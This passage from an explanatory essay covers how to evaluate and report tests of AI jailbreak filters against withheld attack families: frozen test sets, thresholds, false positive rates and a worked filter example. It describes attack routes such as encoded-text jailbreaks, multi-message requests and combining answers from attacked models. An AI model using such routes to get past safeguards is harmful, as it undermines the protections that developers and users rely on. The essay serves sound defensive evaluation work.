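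Russinovich chose among versions by scoring them repeatedly on one set of requests, then scored the chosen version once on a frozen set. The two scores differed by less than five points on the five models with enough frozen requests to compare, including the one that failed. On two other models, Russinovich used different untouched requests, and the scores were seven and nine points lower than on the set used for choosing. Selection may explain some of that drop, but the requests also differed.

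The paper also discloses a leak: the frozen requests had counted toward totals in earlier pass-or-fail checks, although nobody had inspected their individual results. The leak is probably harmless, but readers can judge that for themselves only because the paper disclosed it.

The rules also changed during the study. Russinovich says that the rules preceded the measurements they governed and that amendments are dated, and warns that "registered" refers to this timing, not to a fixed protocol. An amendment is reasonable if a tool breaks or a new model appears. To judge it, a reader needs to know when it was made and when the team first saw the results it affects.

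When one planned analysis failed a check, Russinovich labeled it exploratory, meaning it could suggest a conclusion but not confirm one. The analysis measured whether an attacker could combine 64 answers into a correct one. It was valid only if combining answers worked at least half the time on the undefended model. An automated grader scored one large model above 50%, but people who graded the answers without knowing the earlier verdicts scored it at 29% and 38% on two sets. An analysis that a team adds after seeing the data needs the same label, since the data may have suggested it.

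Registration cannot correct a poor measurement. A language model assigned the fatal-flaw scores, and adjusting them to match a human expert's verdicts roughly halved the defense's estimated benefit. The benefit remained positive on the passing models that the expert's audit covered.

### What a report should state

A reader can check a claim about withheld attacks only if the report gives the following information.

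- **How the evaluator defined the families, and how they differ.** If a reader decides that the nine families use only four mechanisms, the upper bound rises from 28% to 53%. Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft NIST taxonomy, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. This gives evaluators a shared vocabulary, but they still have to explain why the differences between families matter to the defense under test.

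- **Who knew what, and when.** For each family, the report should say whether the designers knew about it, when it became public, and whether anyone had scored an earlier version on it. It should also say whether any language model used in the defense could have trained on descriptions of the attacks. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether "unseen" means absent from the training data or unknown to the designers.

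- **The freeze date.** Designers could have learned from any attack published before this date. The freeze has to cover thresholds and written rules as well as the model, because changing any of them can change which attacks get through.

- **The threshold and the false positive rate.** An attack success rate means little without the false positive rate, especially when attacks are rare. In an example from Arp and colleagues, a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs, which outnumber attacks by 100 to one. It then raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches. The report should also say which data the team used to set the threshold.

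- **The result for each family, and for the worst one.** An average can hide a complete failure, as it did for the attack S10 in the 2015 voice-fraud contest. It can also hide the cost of new data. Fomin notes that the overall gap of 8.4 points between familiar and withheld datasets understates the problem, because some harmless datasets were easy either way and pulled the average toward zero.

- **The attacker's access and budget.** Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, nobody can refute a claim about a defense, or else anyone can refute it trivially. The report should therefore say whether attackers knew the design, had a copy, or could see scores, and how many tries they had. If the defense relies on a secret, such as a key, Carlini and colleagues ask that it be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system.

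- **What failed, and what nobody tested.** Readers may otherwise assume that the defense passed. Arp and colleagues found that the papers discussed only 22% of the pitfalls affecting them. Russinovich lists several kinds of attacker left out of the tests and gives a reason for each, such as someone who combines answers from several attacked models.

- **The version tested.** A result for one version may not hold for the next, as the changes to Anthropic's classifiers showed. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to release the same model that they evaluated, so that others can check the result exactly. If a company can't publish the model, it can at least name the version and list the other protections that were running.

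The threshold needs particular care because a team can disclose it without making clear how it was chosen. Goehausen and Sousa criticize other developers for adjusting thresholds to each dataset, but they give two accounts of how they chose their own single threshold. In one passage, they choose it using the same predictions they use to score the detector, and in another they say it came from separate data. The first method would somewhat inflate the results. When they compare their detector with competitors, they choose new thresholds on the test data and acknowledge that this slightly overstates the scores.

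Overall accuracy can hide missed attacks, so a report needs separate error rates for attacks and harmless inputs. Arp and colleagues tested the malware classifier DREBIN on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's app store and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores. They then repeated the experiment with malicious apps from Google's store. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, but the share of malware DREBIN caught fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. With ten harmless apps for every malicious one, a classifier can miss a lot of malware and still classify nearly all apps correctly.

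The success rate of the most successful single attack can also understate the danger. If one attack succeeds on ten of 100 requests and another on a different ten, an attacker who can use both succeeds on 20. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting the requests on which at least one attack succeeds.

A complete report can still describe a poor test. Carlini and colleagues published a long checklist for evaluating defenses but warned readers not to follow it blindly. They write that a useless defense could satisfy every item, while some of the strongest defenses known at the time failed some. If a report disclosed every detail of a test on nine nearly identical attack families, readers could learn little from it about a different, tenth family, but they could at least see that the nine were too similar.

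### Connecting the result to a decision

A company usually wants to know whether it can release a product, and a score on withheld attacks is not enough to decide that. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers first state what their safeguards must achieve, against whom, and under what assumptions. They should then describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments, and explain in writing why the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute also wants outsiders to gather or assess some of the evidence.

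Stating the requirement first makes gaps in the evidence easier to see. One of the institute's examples is that safeguards must prevent users from using a model for malicious cyberattacks. A withheld-family test of a prompt filter covers only part of that requirement, because it leaves out stolen accounts, routes to the model that bypass the filter, and attacks from families that the evaluator did not include. The developer needs other evidence for those or has to narrow the requirement.

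The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes how a developer could estimate the risk that remains with safeguards in place. A red team first measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer then puts that figure into a model of how far the extra effort would deter real attackers. The resulting risk estimate is more useful for making decisions than a percentage of blocked prompts, but it depends on estimates of how many people would try to get past the safeguards and what they could do with the AI's help. A report should present these estimates separately from the test results, because they may be wrong even if the test was sound.

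The decision also needs a review date. NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI security. In the institute's example, evidence likewise keeps coming in after release, from a source such as a jailbreak bounty, so that the developer can improve the safeguards if the estimated risk becomes unacceptable. The record should keep the original score with its date and version, and list the score for a repaired defense as a new result.

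### One result, written two ways

Suppose a company builds a filter for its chatbot and freezes version 3 on 1 March. Its evaluator has chosen nine families of jailbreaks and kept them out of training and tuning. The designers know about all nine from published papers, but they submit only one version for the test, with the threshold already set.

The evaluator runs 200 attacks from each of nine families, and 27 of the 1,800 get past the filter. The filter does worst on encoded text, where eight of the 200 attacks succeed. It also blocks 90 of 5,000 harmless requests from ordinary users. Two outside attackers who know the design then spend 40 hours each trying to get past the filter, and one succeeds by spreading a request over several messages.

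The company's announcement could read:

> Our filter stops 98.5% of jailbreaks it has never seen, protecting users even from attacks that nobody has invented yet.

The percentage is correct, but the test included no attacks that nobody had invented. The announcement also leaves out the harmless requests that the filter blocked and the attacker who got past it. The same results justify this claim:

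> Version 3 of the filter, frozen on 1 March, blocks most single-message attacks from nine families of published jailbreaks that we kept out of its training and tuning. In our test, 1.5% of all attacks got past it, as did 4% of those in the worst family, encoded text. At the same threshold, which we set before the test, it wrongly blocked 1.8% of harmless requests. Our designers knew about all nine families, and we did not choose the families at random, so we cannot say what share of future families the filter would catch. Even if we had chosen them at random, catching all nine would be consistent with missing up to 28% of families. One of two outside attackers who knew the design got past the filter within 40 hours by spreading a request over several messages. We have not tested images or languages other than English.
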